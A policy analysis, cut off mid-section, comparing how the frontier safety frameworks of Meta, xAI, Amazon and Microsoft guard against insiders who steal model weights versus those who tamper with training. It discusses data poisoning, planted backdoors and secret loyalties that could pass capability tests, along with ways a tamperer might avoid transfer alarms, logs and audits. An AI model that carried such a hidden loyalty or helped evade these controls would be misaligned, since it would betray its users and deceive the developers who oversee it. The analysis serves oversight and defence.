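# Training-integrity language in the frontier safety frameworks of Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft

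## Frontier safety frameworks and the difference between stealing a model and altering it

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Titles vary by company, but most frameworks follow the same plan. The developer names a few catastrophes to which a model might contribute, typically a biological or chemical attack, a large cyberattack, or AI research that moves too fast for humans to supervise. For each, it describes a threshold, the level of capability at which a model would become dangerous. It promises to test its models against these thresholds, and to add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that the model has reached one.

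METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR groups their contents under nine headings, and the one for security is "Model Weight Security". Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Every company except Naver, a South Korean internet company, addresses how to protect them. None of the headings covers training integrity, meaning whether only approved data, code and objectives went into a model's training.

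The exact wording of the frameworks determines whether Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft guard against an insider who alters a model, as distinct from one who steals it. A survey's headings do not establish what the documents contain.

### The Seoul commitments

Most of these documents go back to a promise that governments obtained at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Cohere, G42 and Naver. Four more companies, including Magic and NVIDIA, joined later. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that all sixteen undertook to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France. That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, which is why the earliest versions from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and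 xAI all date from that month.

The commitments are voluntary and brief on security. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents, contains the full text. The signatories promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". An insider is an employee, contractor or executive with legitimate access to the developer's systems. The weights are the only thing these safeguards are meant to protect, and the words "proprietary and unreleased" make most sense if the danger is that secret weights will be stolen or leaked. Nobody needs to steal weights that anyone may download, but an insider could still have altered the model before its release, and every copy would then carry the alteration.

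### The versions compared

Three of the four large developers have since rewritten their frameworks, partly because the law now requires them. California's SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review's summary. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states on its first page that the company complies with that law, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) follows the risk categories in the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's report card on AI companies, judges the newer frameworks to be fuller but says they have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

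Most of the dates come from the documents themselves. Microsoft prints them in the page footers of the 2025 and 2026 editions of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The change log at the end of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists the February 2025 text as the initial version, although the archived copy of Meta (2025) is numbered 1.1. The date of xAI's earliest draft comes from a file name in the list of links in the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). No successor to Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has been found.

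| Developer | Date | Title | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, Version 1 | Tracks weapons, cyberoperations and advanced autonomy |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Apparently still the current text |
| Meta | February 3, 2025 | Frontier AI Framework | Covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks |
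| Meta | April 7, 2026 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Version 2 | Adds loss of control; the response to critical risk changes from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" |
| xAI | February 20, 2025 | Risk Management Framework (draft) | Covers malicious use and loss of control |
| xAI | August 2025 | Risk Management Framework | No longer a draft |
| xAI | December 30, 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Written to comply with SB 53 |
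| xAI | June 30, 2026 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Adds harmful manipulation as a risk area |

xAI has meanwhile changed owners and names. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in a deal that Musk announced on February 2, 2026, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). In July it became SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. Musk announced yet another name, SpaceXSI, in early October, a change covered by Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. There was no date for it at the time, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*. The June framework falls between the purchase and the July renaming, and the company issued it in the name of xAI LLC.

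### Two employees

An employee with legitimate access who acts in bad faith could steal a model or tamper with it. Stealing could involve copying the newest model's weights to a server outside the company, which security engineers call exfiltration. Tampering means any unauthorized change to a model or to what shapes its behavior. For example, an employee who works on training data could secretly add examples that teach the model to favor a particular person whenever that person's interests are at stake and behave normally otherwise, all without moving anything outside the company.

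Stealing a model requires moving a lot of data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Encryption at rest makes a stolen disk unreadable without the key. A cap on outgoing bandwidth slows the transfer, so that copying two terabytes at ten megabits per second takes more than eighteen days. An alarm on large transfers gives the security team a chance to notice the theft in that time and cut the connection.

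These defenses do not stop someone who tampers with the training data. A few hundred short documents come to perhaps a megabyte, and they come in through the tools the data team uses every day rather than going out, so they do not trigger the bandwidth cap or the transfer alarm. Encryption does not help, because the training program must have the key to read its data and save its results. It decrypts the doctored examples along with the rest and trains on them. The resulting checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, is properly encrypted but already altered. Even a strict list of who may read the weights would not have prevented the change, since the tamperer may never have opened a weights file.

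*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents could give language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. A loyalty that operates across many situations is harder to plant and would probably take more data, though hardly terabytes.

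Defenses against theft and tampering overlap somewhat. Background checks, activity logs and narrow access rights hinder both. An insider can also tamper by editing a checkpoint directly, and a developer can defend against that by restricting who may write to the weights, as well as who may read them. But the control aimed at doctored data is change control, which requires that a change be recorded and that someone other than the person who made it review and approve it before it takes effect. A developer could have excellent protection against theft and still lack change control.

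Theft and tampering also have different consequences. A theft leaves the developer's own model unchanged, and the harm depends on what the thief does with the copy. If someone tampers with the model, the developer ships the altered version to its customers under its own name and with its own safety report.

### What a tamperer could gain

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the most serious version of the threat. Seizing a state has so far required many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and their ability to refuse has been a check on power. If AI systems take over the helpers' work, that check weakens, and it becomes very important whom the systems obey. One danger the paper describes is a secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its users and the law but advances the interests of whoever planted the loyalty. Because AI systems increasingly help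 to build their successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on, and an unnoticed change in one company's training run might turn up years later in systems that an army relies on.

Much of this argument concerns the leaders of AI companies, who have more to gain from a secret loyalty than junior engineers do and more power to override controls. A rule that exempts executives therefore leaves out the people it most needs to cover. The usual tests in frontier safety frameworks could also miss a planted loyalty. They measure what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but a planted loyalty changes whom the model serves and could leave its test scores unchanged.

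All this is a forecast, and nobody has publicly shown a planted loyalty of this kind in a deployed frontier model. The forecast depends on two assumptions, that such a loyalty could survive both the developer's tests and everyday use by millions of people, and that a small group could install one without a colleague noticing. Developers can do the most about the second, because a rule against anyone changing training data on their own would force a tamperer to find an accomplice or deceive a reviewer.

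An insider has already interfered with training in a cruder way. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with an AI model's training. Rumors had claimed damage involving about 8,000 graphics processors and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these exaggerated and denied any effect on its commercial products. In November, Chinese media reported that the company was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) for allegedly manipulating code to sabotage the team's training runs.

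If the allegation is right, someone junior could reach the training process of a large developer. The allegation is not evidence that any model has a hidden behavior. Sabotage of this sort is also easier to catch than a planted behavior, because researchers notice when a run fails but have much less reason to investigate a run that went well and produced a model with one extra disposition.

### How insider safeguards came to mean weight security

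In July 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for proprietary and unreleased weights. The Seoul signatories repeated that phrase almost word for word ten months later. The White House version also committed companies to treating unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limiting access to staff whose jobs required it, and running an insider-threat program comparable to the protections for their most valuable trade secrets. A program modeled on trade-secret protection is designed to detect leaks, because a trade secret loses its value when it gets out.

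At the end of May 2024, days after the Seoul summit, the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues. They catalogued 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get at its weights, and defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker that the developer could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
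- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

The insider on RAND's scale is a thief with roughly the resources of a criminal gang. The scale has influenced Microsoft, which cites the RAND report among its sources of best practice. Microsoft aims to protect high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which closely matches RAND's third level.

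There were good reasons to put theft first. A developer cannot take stolen weights back, and the thief can retrain them to remove the model's refusals, which makes most of a framework's other safeguards moot. Several of RAND's measures, such as cutting the number of people with access, would also hinder tampering. But the levels measure resistance to theft, so a developer could reach a higher level without checking who approved changes to the training data.

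More recent texts cover altering a model as well as stealing it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, and Meta has used the phrase "tampering or exfiltration" since April 2026. Both wordings are still about protecting the weights. Editing the training data changes the weights, but through a training run that the developer authorized, so it is unclear whether either wording covers it.

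### Questions for each framework

Given this history, the word "insider" in a framework proves little by itself. Five questions help to establish what a security clause covers:

- Which asset does it protect? It may be the weights alone, or also the training data and code, the guardrails (filters around a model that block harmful inputs or outputs) and the system prompt (standing instructions that change a model's behavior without retraining).
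- Which harm does it address? "Stolen" and "unauthorized transfer" describe copying, while "modification" and "tampering" describe change.
- Which adversary does the company have in mind: an outside hacker, an employee, or also an executive who can overrule the security team?
- Which control does it name? Encryption and transfer monitoring work against the thief. A two-person rule, under which no one can carry out a sensitive action alone, works against the tamperer too if it extends to training data and code.
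- What proof does it offer that the control exists, beyond the company's word?

The answers also differ in how binding they are. Microsoft presents its measures for high-risk models as "examples of requirements", so it does not promise to use each of them. It also cites outside standards, including NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. That catalog includes change control, but citing it as best practice does not commit Microsoft to any particular control.

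If a framework doesn't mention a control, that is only weak evidence that the company lacks it. Large software companies commonly require a second engineer to approve code changes, and Amazon or Microsoft may do the same for training data without having seen a reason to mention it in a document about catastrophic risk. The omission does, however, leave outsiders without a public promise to hold the company to.

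## Protection of model weights against theft and tampering

Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft all publicly promise to protect their model weights. Only Meta names alteration as a harm to prevent, and it has done so only since April 2026. xAI refers to theft and "unauthorized transfer", Microsoft to theft, and Amazon to "unauthorized access". None of them mentions training data or training code in these clauses.

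### Meta's change from "hacking" to "tampering"

Meta's February 2025 framework tied security to three risk tiers. It limited access to "a core research team" for models in the high tier and to "a small number of experts" for models in the critical tier. Both tiers also included protections against "hacking or exfiltration". "Hacking" could include tampering, since a hacker could alter the weights as well as copy them. But neither term covered an employee who used existing access to edit a checkpoint. The access limits were the better protection against such an insider because they reduced the number of people who could do this.

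In April 2026 Meta replaced "hacking" with "tampering" in both tiers. It also wrote that strong weight security is important during development to prevent "unauthorized access, modification, or exfiltration", but that sentence states an opinion and promises nothing. In the next sentence Meta makes a promise, saying it maintains a baseline of controls against exfiltration or tampering by "internal and external threat actors". This is the only clause in the four frameworks that plainly covers an employee who alters weights, because it mentions both tampering and internal actors.

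The same revision removed the fixed limits on who may have access. Meta now promises "heightened access controls" in both tiers, without specifying which people or how many. An auditor could check a rule that only a core research team has access to a model, but cannot judge whether controls are "heightened" because the framework does not describe the ordinary level of control.

Meta acknowledges a conflict that may explain the edit. It writes that strictly narrowing access to the weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a broader team has to work with the model. This conflict hardly arose in 2025, when Meta said it would stop developing a critical model that it could not make safer, since a handful of experts can guard a model that nobody is working on. The 2026 text allows development to continue once safeguards have reduced the risk, so more people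 need access for longer. Transfer monitoring can partly offset the added risk of theft, but not of tampering. Unauthorized changes are also easiest to make and explain away while many people can change the model.

At the critical tier, Meta promises protection only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This qualifier was introduced in 2025 and remains in the 2026 text. The high tier has never had it, so Meta's promise is weaker for the more dangerous model. Meta may have reasoned that a critical model would attract state intelligence services, which no company can be sure of keeping out. That would explain "technically feasible", but "commercially practicable" is about cost, and Meta does not say how much cost it would accept. The 2026 text adds that the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, or both oversee access at this tier. This makes it harder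 for a junior employee to widen access quietly, but does not protect against an officer who wants to alter the model.

Meta's change log omits both the addition of "tampering" and the removal of the fixed access limits. It lists the new name, thresholds and risk areas, and the new rules on governance and transparency, but its only reference to security is "security processes commensurate with the threshold". Yet Meta commits in the same document to recording a justification for its modifications in that log. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material modification to a framework.

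It is debatable whether these edits are material. The change of noun could be a minor wording fix, but removing the restriction to a core research team changes who may access the model. Meta gives no reason for the edits in the log, so outsiders cannot tell whether it added new controls against tampering in 2026 or described its existing controls more accurately.

### xAI's broader adversaries and unchanged harm

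xAI began with a single sentence. In its draft of February 20, 2025, xAI said it intended to adopt security standards sufficient to prevent Grok, its model, "from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". In August xAI (2025) reported that it had implemented such standards, and it replaced "Grok" with "critical model information". That phrase could cover more than the weights, perhaps the model's design or its training code, but xAI did not define it. The verb was still "stolen".

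On December 30 xAI (2025) kept the sentence about theft and added encryption of weights, role-based access controls, and real-time monitoring. Role-based access controls limit what people may open or change according to their jobs. They can hinder tampering if fewer people may change the weights than may read them, but xAI does not say whether this is the case. The stated purpose of the monitoring is "to prevent unauthorized transfer", which addresses theft.

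In June xAI (2026) dropped the sentence about the motivated non-state actor and promised instead to maintain a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its measures should withstand, including sophisticated non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored actors. This is a much more serious list of adversaries than in the 2025 texts. The term "Security Goal" appears to come from the European Union's code of practice, which xAI cites for its risk categories. xAI promises to review the Goal every year but does not promise to publish it. The Goal might well address insiders who alter a model, but the public text does not. It lists the same three practices as in December, with the same words about unauthorized transfer.

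xAI also says that it based its standards on NIST SP 800-171. This is a US government standard for protecting the confidentiality of sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' systems. It does include requirements on changes to those systems, but its main purpose is to prevent leaks.

xAI's June text uses the word "integrity" in its security section, in a sentence about the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of personal data and user content", a formula common in data-protection law. xAI is promising that nobody will corrupt what users have entrusted to it. That promise does not cover training integrity, because an insider could change how Grok behaves without touching any user's data.

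The security measures xAI has added beyond protecting the weights address theft rather than tampering. Every version of its framework since August 2025 has included measures against large-scale extraction of Grok's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps the model writes before it answers. A competitor can copy many of Grok's abilities by training its own model on these traces, a technique known as distillation, without breaking into xAI's systems.

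### Theft at Microsoft, unauthorized access at Amazon

Microsoft's security clause hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions of its framework. The 2026 edition removed a duplicate paragraph, apparently a printing error. In both editions, Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models, including against "insider threats", a phrase broad enough to include tampering. Its examples are restricted access, encrypted weights and red teaming, in which a team attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The red team is supposed to simulate actors "seeking to steal the model weights", so it would try to copy the weights out but would not test whether anyone noticed an unapproved change to a training run.

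Microsoft says that its security requirements for models at critical risk "will likely include" the use of "tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging". It says "likely" because it regards security for such models as immature. "Tamper-resistant" here describes developers' computers rather than the model weights, but such computers would still make it harder for an employee tampering with a model to switch off the logs.

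Microsoft made one addition on weights in the 2026 edition, outside the security chapter. It now names RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting "unreleased model weights" but does not say which level it aims for. The 2025 edition already listed the RAND report by title among its sources of best practice, so the new sentence makes the reference more specific without adding a commitment. Since those levels concern theft, the addition does not address tampering.

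Amazon uses a broader phrase, saying its security measures should prevent "unauthorized access to model weights" and to the guardrails around a model. An attacker could otherwise remove or bypass the guardrails and release the model's dangerous abilities. That is a kind of alteration, though the attacker's aim is to unlock the model rather than to plant something in it. "Unauthorized access" covers editing weights as well as copying them, but it does not clearly cover an employee authorized to work on the weights. Amazon also mentions "back door" access to its models, meaning a hidden way into the system rather than a planted behavior.

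Amazon gives more technical detail than the other three. It encrypts checkpoints of models developed on its own cloud with AES-256 in GCM mode. This mode keeps the data secret and also computes a short tag from the key and the encrypted data. Decryption fails if the data no longer match the tag, so the training program could not open a stored checkpoint that someone had edited without the key. An engineer authorized to use the key could still decrypt the checkpoint, alter it and encrypt it again with a valid tag.

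Amazon requires engineers to belong to the correct "Critical Permission Groups" and log in with a hardware token before they can work on any model systems or data. Together with the encryption, this means that only members of those groups, or someone who takes over their accounts, can tamper with stored checkpoints.

### California's wording

The newer wording very probably follows California's SB 53. Meta's "unauthorized access, modification, or exfiltration" is almost identical to the law's definition of one kind of reportable incident, while xAI's "unauthorized transfer" and Microsoft's "unreleased model weights" match phrases in its clause on cybersecurity practices. That clause also covers "modification", but neither xAI nor Microsoft adopted the word.

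Omitting the word "modification" does not necessarily break the law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers shortly before the bill became law, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and requires them only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A strict reader could object that a large developer must still describe its approach to modification, however modest, and that a passage about transfer alone covers half of the subject. xAI and Microsoft could answer that encryption and access controls protect against both.

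### When the protections apply

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also use their capability thresholds to decide how strongly to protect a model's weights. xAI does not.

| Developer and text in force | Protection below the thresholds | What brings stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | A baseline against exfiltration or tampering, for models that Meta releases | The model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe in cybersecurity, in chemistry and biology, or through loss of control |
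| xAI, June 2026 | The whole security clause | No capability trigger |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | "Robust baseline security protection", with no details | A high or critical score for weapons, cyberoperations or autonomy |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Company-wide practices, including encrypted checkpoints | The model reaches a critical threshold for weapons, cyberoperations or automated AI research |

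The thresholds are high. Amazon's threshold for weapons, for example, is met only if a model could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Microsoft has not yet set risk levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, the two risks it added in 2026, so a model that was good at manipulating people would not move to a higher security level for that reason.

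Triggers of this kind are well suited to theft, because the harm from a stolen model depends largely on what the model can do. If it is no better than models anyone can download, stealing it gains the thief little and does the public little harm. If it could help someone make a pathogen, the theft may be a disaster. It makes sense to protect the most capable models most heavily, especially since strict security slows research.

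The harm from tampering depends much more on who relies on the model. Suppose a company has a mid-sized model that falls below every threshold, and millions of programmers use it to write routine code. An insider trains it to insert a subtle security flaw whenever it works on a certain kind of payment software. The model is no more capable than before and still could not help anyone build a weapon, but the insider now has a way into every business that installs the code. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks would not have required any of the measures they reserve for models above a threshold.

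The stricter controls also start too late to prevent tampering earlier in training. A company discovers that a model has crossed a threshold by testing a version that is already partly or fully trained. Amazon tests during training and again before deployment. Microsoft starts during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, and tests again after each later stage. Meta typically repeats its evaluations as a model nears or reaches the end of training. The delay matters little for theft, because there is no dangerous model to steal until the dangerous abilities appear. But a tamperer may have doctored the training data months earlier, in which case the stricter controls would protect weights that already carry the alteration.

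Thresholds still have some merit, because a hidden loyalty could do more damage in a model that can carry out long tasks on its own, and Microsoft explicitly wants to avoid burdening less capable models. But a trigger designed for tampering would also depend on how many people use a model, which systems it can reach, and whether it helps to train its successors. None of the four companies bases its weight security on these factors. xAI comes closest in its June text, where it says it may re-evaluate a model if the model's use, or its integration into xAI's own systems, materially increases risk, but the increased risk does not itself trigger stricter security.

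For most models, then, the baseline matters more than the tiers. Microsoft does not say what its baseline contains, so readers cannot tell whether it includes any protection against tampering. In 2025 the baseline covered models that Microsoft expected to be at the frontier or had pre-trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Since 2026 it has covered any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, as well as models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned. This change probably brings more models under the baseline.

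Meta's baseline includes tampering, but it applies to "Frontier AI models we release". Meta's glossary distinguishes internal deployment, in which only Meta's staff can use a model, from closed and open releases. Read literally, the baseline would exclude a model that Meta kept for its own researchers. An alteration in such a model could still reach the public through the models it helps to build. Meta may not have intended this gap, since it refers to protecting models during development immediately before mentioning the baseline.

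### Whether Meta's "tampering" reaches training

Meta's wording is the broadest, and it arguably covers an employee who doctors training data. Meta defines development as "training, fine-tuning, and evaluating" a model before deployment or release. Its sentence about unauthorized modification refers to that period, and to modification "of the model" rather than of a stored file. On this reading, an employee who secretly adds examples to an approved dataset modifies the model during development without authorization.

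The rest of the wording suggests that Meta did not have training data in mind. The measures in that sentence are "model weight security measures". In the risk tiers, Meta again wants to protect the weights from tampering, by controlling access to them. Those controls do not hinder someone who adds documents to a dataset, so it would be strange for Meta to name only them if it had meant to cover training data.

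The narrower reading is therefore more plausible, with "tampering" covering the weights at every stage, including checkpoints that Meta saves in the middle of training, but not the data and code that produce them. On this reading, Meta promises to prevent an employee from replacing a checkpoint with an edited copy between two stages of training, but not from changing the examples for the next stage or the code that scores the model's answers, although the finished model might behave in exactly the same way.

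An engineer with permission to fine-tune models might run an unapproved fine-tune and pass off the resulting weights as the official version. This would fit Meta's wording, because the weights would have changed without authorization. But access controls would not have stopped the change, because the engineer would have used only legitimate access. To catch it, Meta would need a record of which run produced which checkpoint, and a second person to compare that record with the runs it had approved.

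## How the frameworks treat employees as a threat

Access controls do little against an engineer who misuses access the job requires. A company can also vet its staff, watch what they do, split sensitive work between people, and give colleagues a safe way to report what they notice. Amazon describes such controls in some detail. Microsoft, xAI and Meta mention insiders but say much less about how they guard against them.

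### Amazon's controls on its staff

Amazon puts nearly all of its staff controls in an appendix on the security practices it already applies across the company. This makes them more concrete than the other companies' promises about future models, but less binding, because Amazon does not commit to keeping any particular measure.

Amazon requires background checks for employment, as far as local law allows. A check might turn up a fraud conviction or an invented employer, and it is about as useful for screening out someone who would tamper with a model as someone who would steal one. It cannot reveal that an engineer will develop a grievance or take a bribe three years later.

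After hiring employees, Amazon monitors their access to sensitive resources for unusual patterns, and a security team investigates where necessary. Its examples of these resources are code repositories, wiki pages and design documents, which a spy would want to read. An engineer who suddenly opens hundreds of files from another team's project stands out, but one who adds doctored examples to a dataset they edit every day does not, because their access is normal. Monitoring might still catch a tamperer at the planning stage, for example if someone on a data team began reading about the safety tests that the altered model would have to pass.

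Employees must log in again at least once a day with a hardware token, a physical device that someone with only a stolen password does not have. The token does not stop employees from misusing their own accounts, but it makes it harder for them to use a colleague's. A two-person rule depends on this, because otherwise an employee who knew a colleague's password could supply both approvals.

The two-person rule is the control in the appendix that best fits tampering. Amazon applies such rules to all code check-ins and to "more sensitive operations", which it mentions in a passage about logging in to corporate systems but does not list. In the passage on AI infrastructure, Amazon mentions permission groups, tokens and encryption, but not a two-person rule. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon requires two people to start a training run, change the mix of data or replace a checkpoint.

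Amazon also separates duties. Engineers have no privileged access to services that they neither build nor operate, and the people who run the data centers cannot reach the software on the machines. This greatly reduces the number of people who could tamper with a model, but the team that trains it still has privileged access to its own work. Dividing duties within the training process would give stronger protection, because the people who prepare the data could not also launch the run and approve the result. Amazon does not say whether it does this.

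Amazon automatically updates permissions within each team as people's jobs and on-call shifts change. It also regularly audits its Critical Permission Groups, the lists of people who may carry out privileged operations on live systems, to keep them as short as possible. Such an audit would find a former team member who still had access, but it would not examine how current members had used theirs.

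Amazon has removed all human access to the systems behind some core services. No employee can log in to the machines that run its key-management service or to the hardware layer beneath the servers on which it trains models. A cloud administrator should therefore be unable to edit a model's weights in memory during training. The people who set up the training run could still alter the model, because the servers carry out their instructions. Staff must get permission before using emergency access to other services that still need it. Amazon logs what they do, and some sensitive actions set off an alarm.

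### Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Microsoft promises protection against insiders at the high tier. Its one example aimed at staff is restricting access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. This excludes most employees, but core researchers are also the people best placed to alter a model without anyone noticing.

Microsoft says it will "likely" require tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging at the critical tier. Logs can help detect theft because software can flag a large transfer, but a person has to read an edit to a dataset and judge whether it was wrong. Logs are therefore mostly useful against tampering for reconstructing what happened once somebody suspects a problem.

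In its 2025 texts, xAI aimed only to stop a "motivated non-state actor". The blog ailabwatch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that such an actor can compromise an insider, so a company very vulnerable to insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. It pointed out that, a week after the August text, Musk said an engineer had downloaded xAI's entire code repository. If so, xAI's controls failed to prevent theft, but the incident does not show whether the engineer could also have changed the code unnoticed.

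xAI first named insiders as adversaries in June 2026, when it also wrote that it manages access through "least-privilege principles, role-based authorization, and regular reviews". Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires. But the quoted statement is in a paragraph about protecting personal data and user content, so it may not apply to the systems xAI uses to train Grok. The same paragraph mentions "personnel safeguards", which could mean vetting, training or confidentiality agreements.

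Meta has named "internal and external threat actors" since April 2026, but the only control on staff it describes is restricted access to weights. The preparedness reports it publishes for new frontier releases may give more detail, as Meta promises they will include an overview of its practices "against external or internal threats".

### The industry's own guidance

Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the news list on the Forum's *Publications* page. Two months later, the Forum issued a short guide that includes advice on insiders.

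The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends that firms give staff the least access they need and use "quorum-based" controls, which require two or more privileged administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks. It also recommends keeping access records current, monitoring behavior for anomalies, labeling sensitive information, and training employees to recognize insider threats. Amazon's background checks go beyond the guide, which does not mention them.

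The guide is mainly about theft, loss and misuse, and it mentions tampering only as a reason to keep backups. A company that followed it would still be fairly well protected against tampering, because a quorum works against an insider whatever their aim. The Forum calls its recommendations a starting point that may not suit every firm, and its members' frameworks vary accordingly.

| Measure | Amazon | Microsoft | xAI | Meta |
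|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Background checks | None stated | "Personnel safeguards", unexplained | None stated |
| Monitoring of staff | Unusual access to code and documents | Enhanced logging, "likely", at the critical tier | Monitoring for unauthorized transfer | None stated |
| Limits on access | Least privilege and audited permission groups | Core research, safety and security teams, as an example at the high tier | Least privilege, roles and regular reviews | "Heightened access controls" at the high and critical tiers |
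| Two-person rule | All code check-ins and unspecified "more sensitive operations" | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Separation of duties | Between engineering teams | Experts outside the development team decide on external evaluators | None stated | Training teams do not see some of the tests |

As the last row shows, Meta withholds certain evaluations from the teams that train its models, so that the models do not end up fitted to the tests. This also helps against tampering, which Meta may not have intended, because an insider on a training team who altered a model would find it harder to adjust the alteration until the model passed.

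Microsoft lists the Forum's work among its sources of security best practice, but it applies those practices only "as relevant and appropriate", so the citation does not commit it to the quorum rule. xAI referred to the Forum's best practices in December 2025, giving red-teaming as its example, but removed the reference in June.

### Executives and system owners

Most of these controls assume that the insider is fairly junior. Suppose the head of a fine-tuning team wants the next model to favor a business partner. The manager asks one engineer to add a set of examples, describes the work as a confidential customer project, and asks a second engineer to approve the change. Both engineers report to the manager. Two people have handled the change, the logs are accurate, and nobody has exceeded their access rights.

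A two-person rule restrains a manager only if the second person can refuse without risking their job, which in practice means an approver from outside the manager's chain of command. None of the four companies promises such an approver for changes to a model. Amazon comes closest, because every AI project there must pass a security and safety review by a central security team. But the review covers a project as a whole, and Amazon does not say that the reviewers look at individual datasets.

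System owners are also dangerous because they can hide misuse. An administrator who controls a permission group could add an accomplice and remove the name before the next audit, and one who controls the logs could switch them off. The usual defense is to copy the logs immediately to a system that a different team runs, and to treat any gap as an incident. None of the frameworks describes this arrangement, though Amazon's separation between teams may achieve it if a separate team runs the logging service. Microsoft's tamper-resistant workstations would protect the record on an engineer's own computer, but probably not from whoever administers the central log.

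Amazon's removal of human access is the most robust measure against senior people, because even an employee under pressure from an executive cannot log in to a machine that has no login. It suits infrastructure that rarely needs human judgment. Training a model needs a lot of human judgment, so a company cannot remove people's access in the same way and has to make them check each other.

### Who approves risk decisions

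No framework explains who may grant an exception to a control on staff. The companies say more about who decides whether a dangerous model may go ahead. This gives some idea of how much authority one executive holds, although those decisions concern a model's capabilities rather than whether someone has altered it.

At Amazon, the team that tests a model must report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president responsible for developing the model, the Chief Security Officer, and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and decides whether to launch. The head of model development therefore cannot conceal a bad result. However, this process applies only when a model crosses a capability threshold, and a tampered model might not cross one.

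Microsoft gives the final decision to the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates". They receive a written recommendation and must judge whether it was made in good faith. This is a useful check on a dishonest project team, but a weaker one if the officers delegate to someone close to the project. Microsoft says its framework is also subject to independent internal audit and board oversight.

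Meta gives more authority to fewer people. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's risk level, which determines the security the model must have. One passage in the framework allows either officer to approve deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, so the two are not independent of each other. However, an internal governance function reviews Meta's risk management, and the board oversees compliance.

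xAI names nobody. It will proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but does not say who determines this. It assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents. In xAI's December 2025 text the risk owners also carried out the periodic audits of whether the company was following its framework, so they were partly checking their own work. The June text removes that duty and refers instead to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews".

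### Reporting a colleague or a superior

When a manager tries to tamper with training, the engineers who receive the odd request may be the only people able to stop it. Whether they speak up depends on what they are allowed to report, who reads the report, and what happens to them afterwards.

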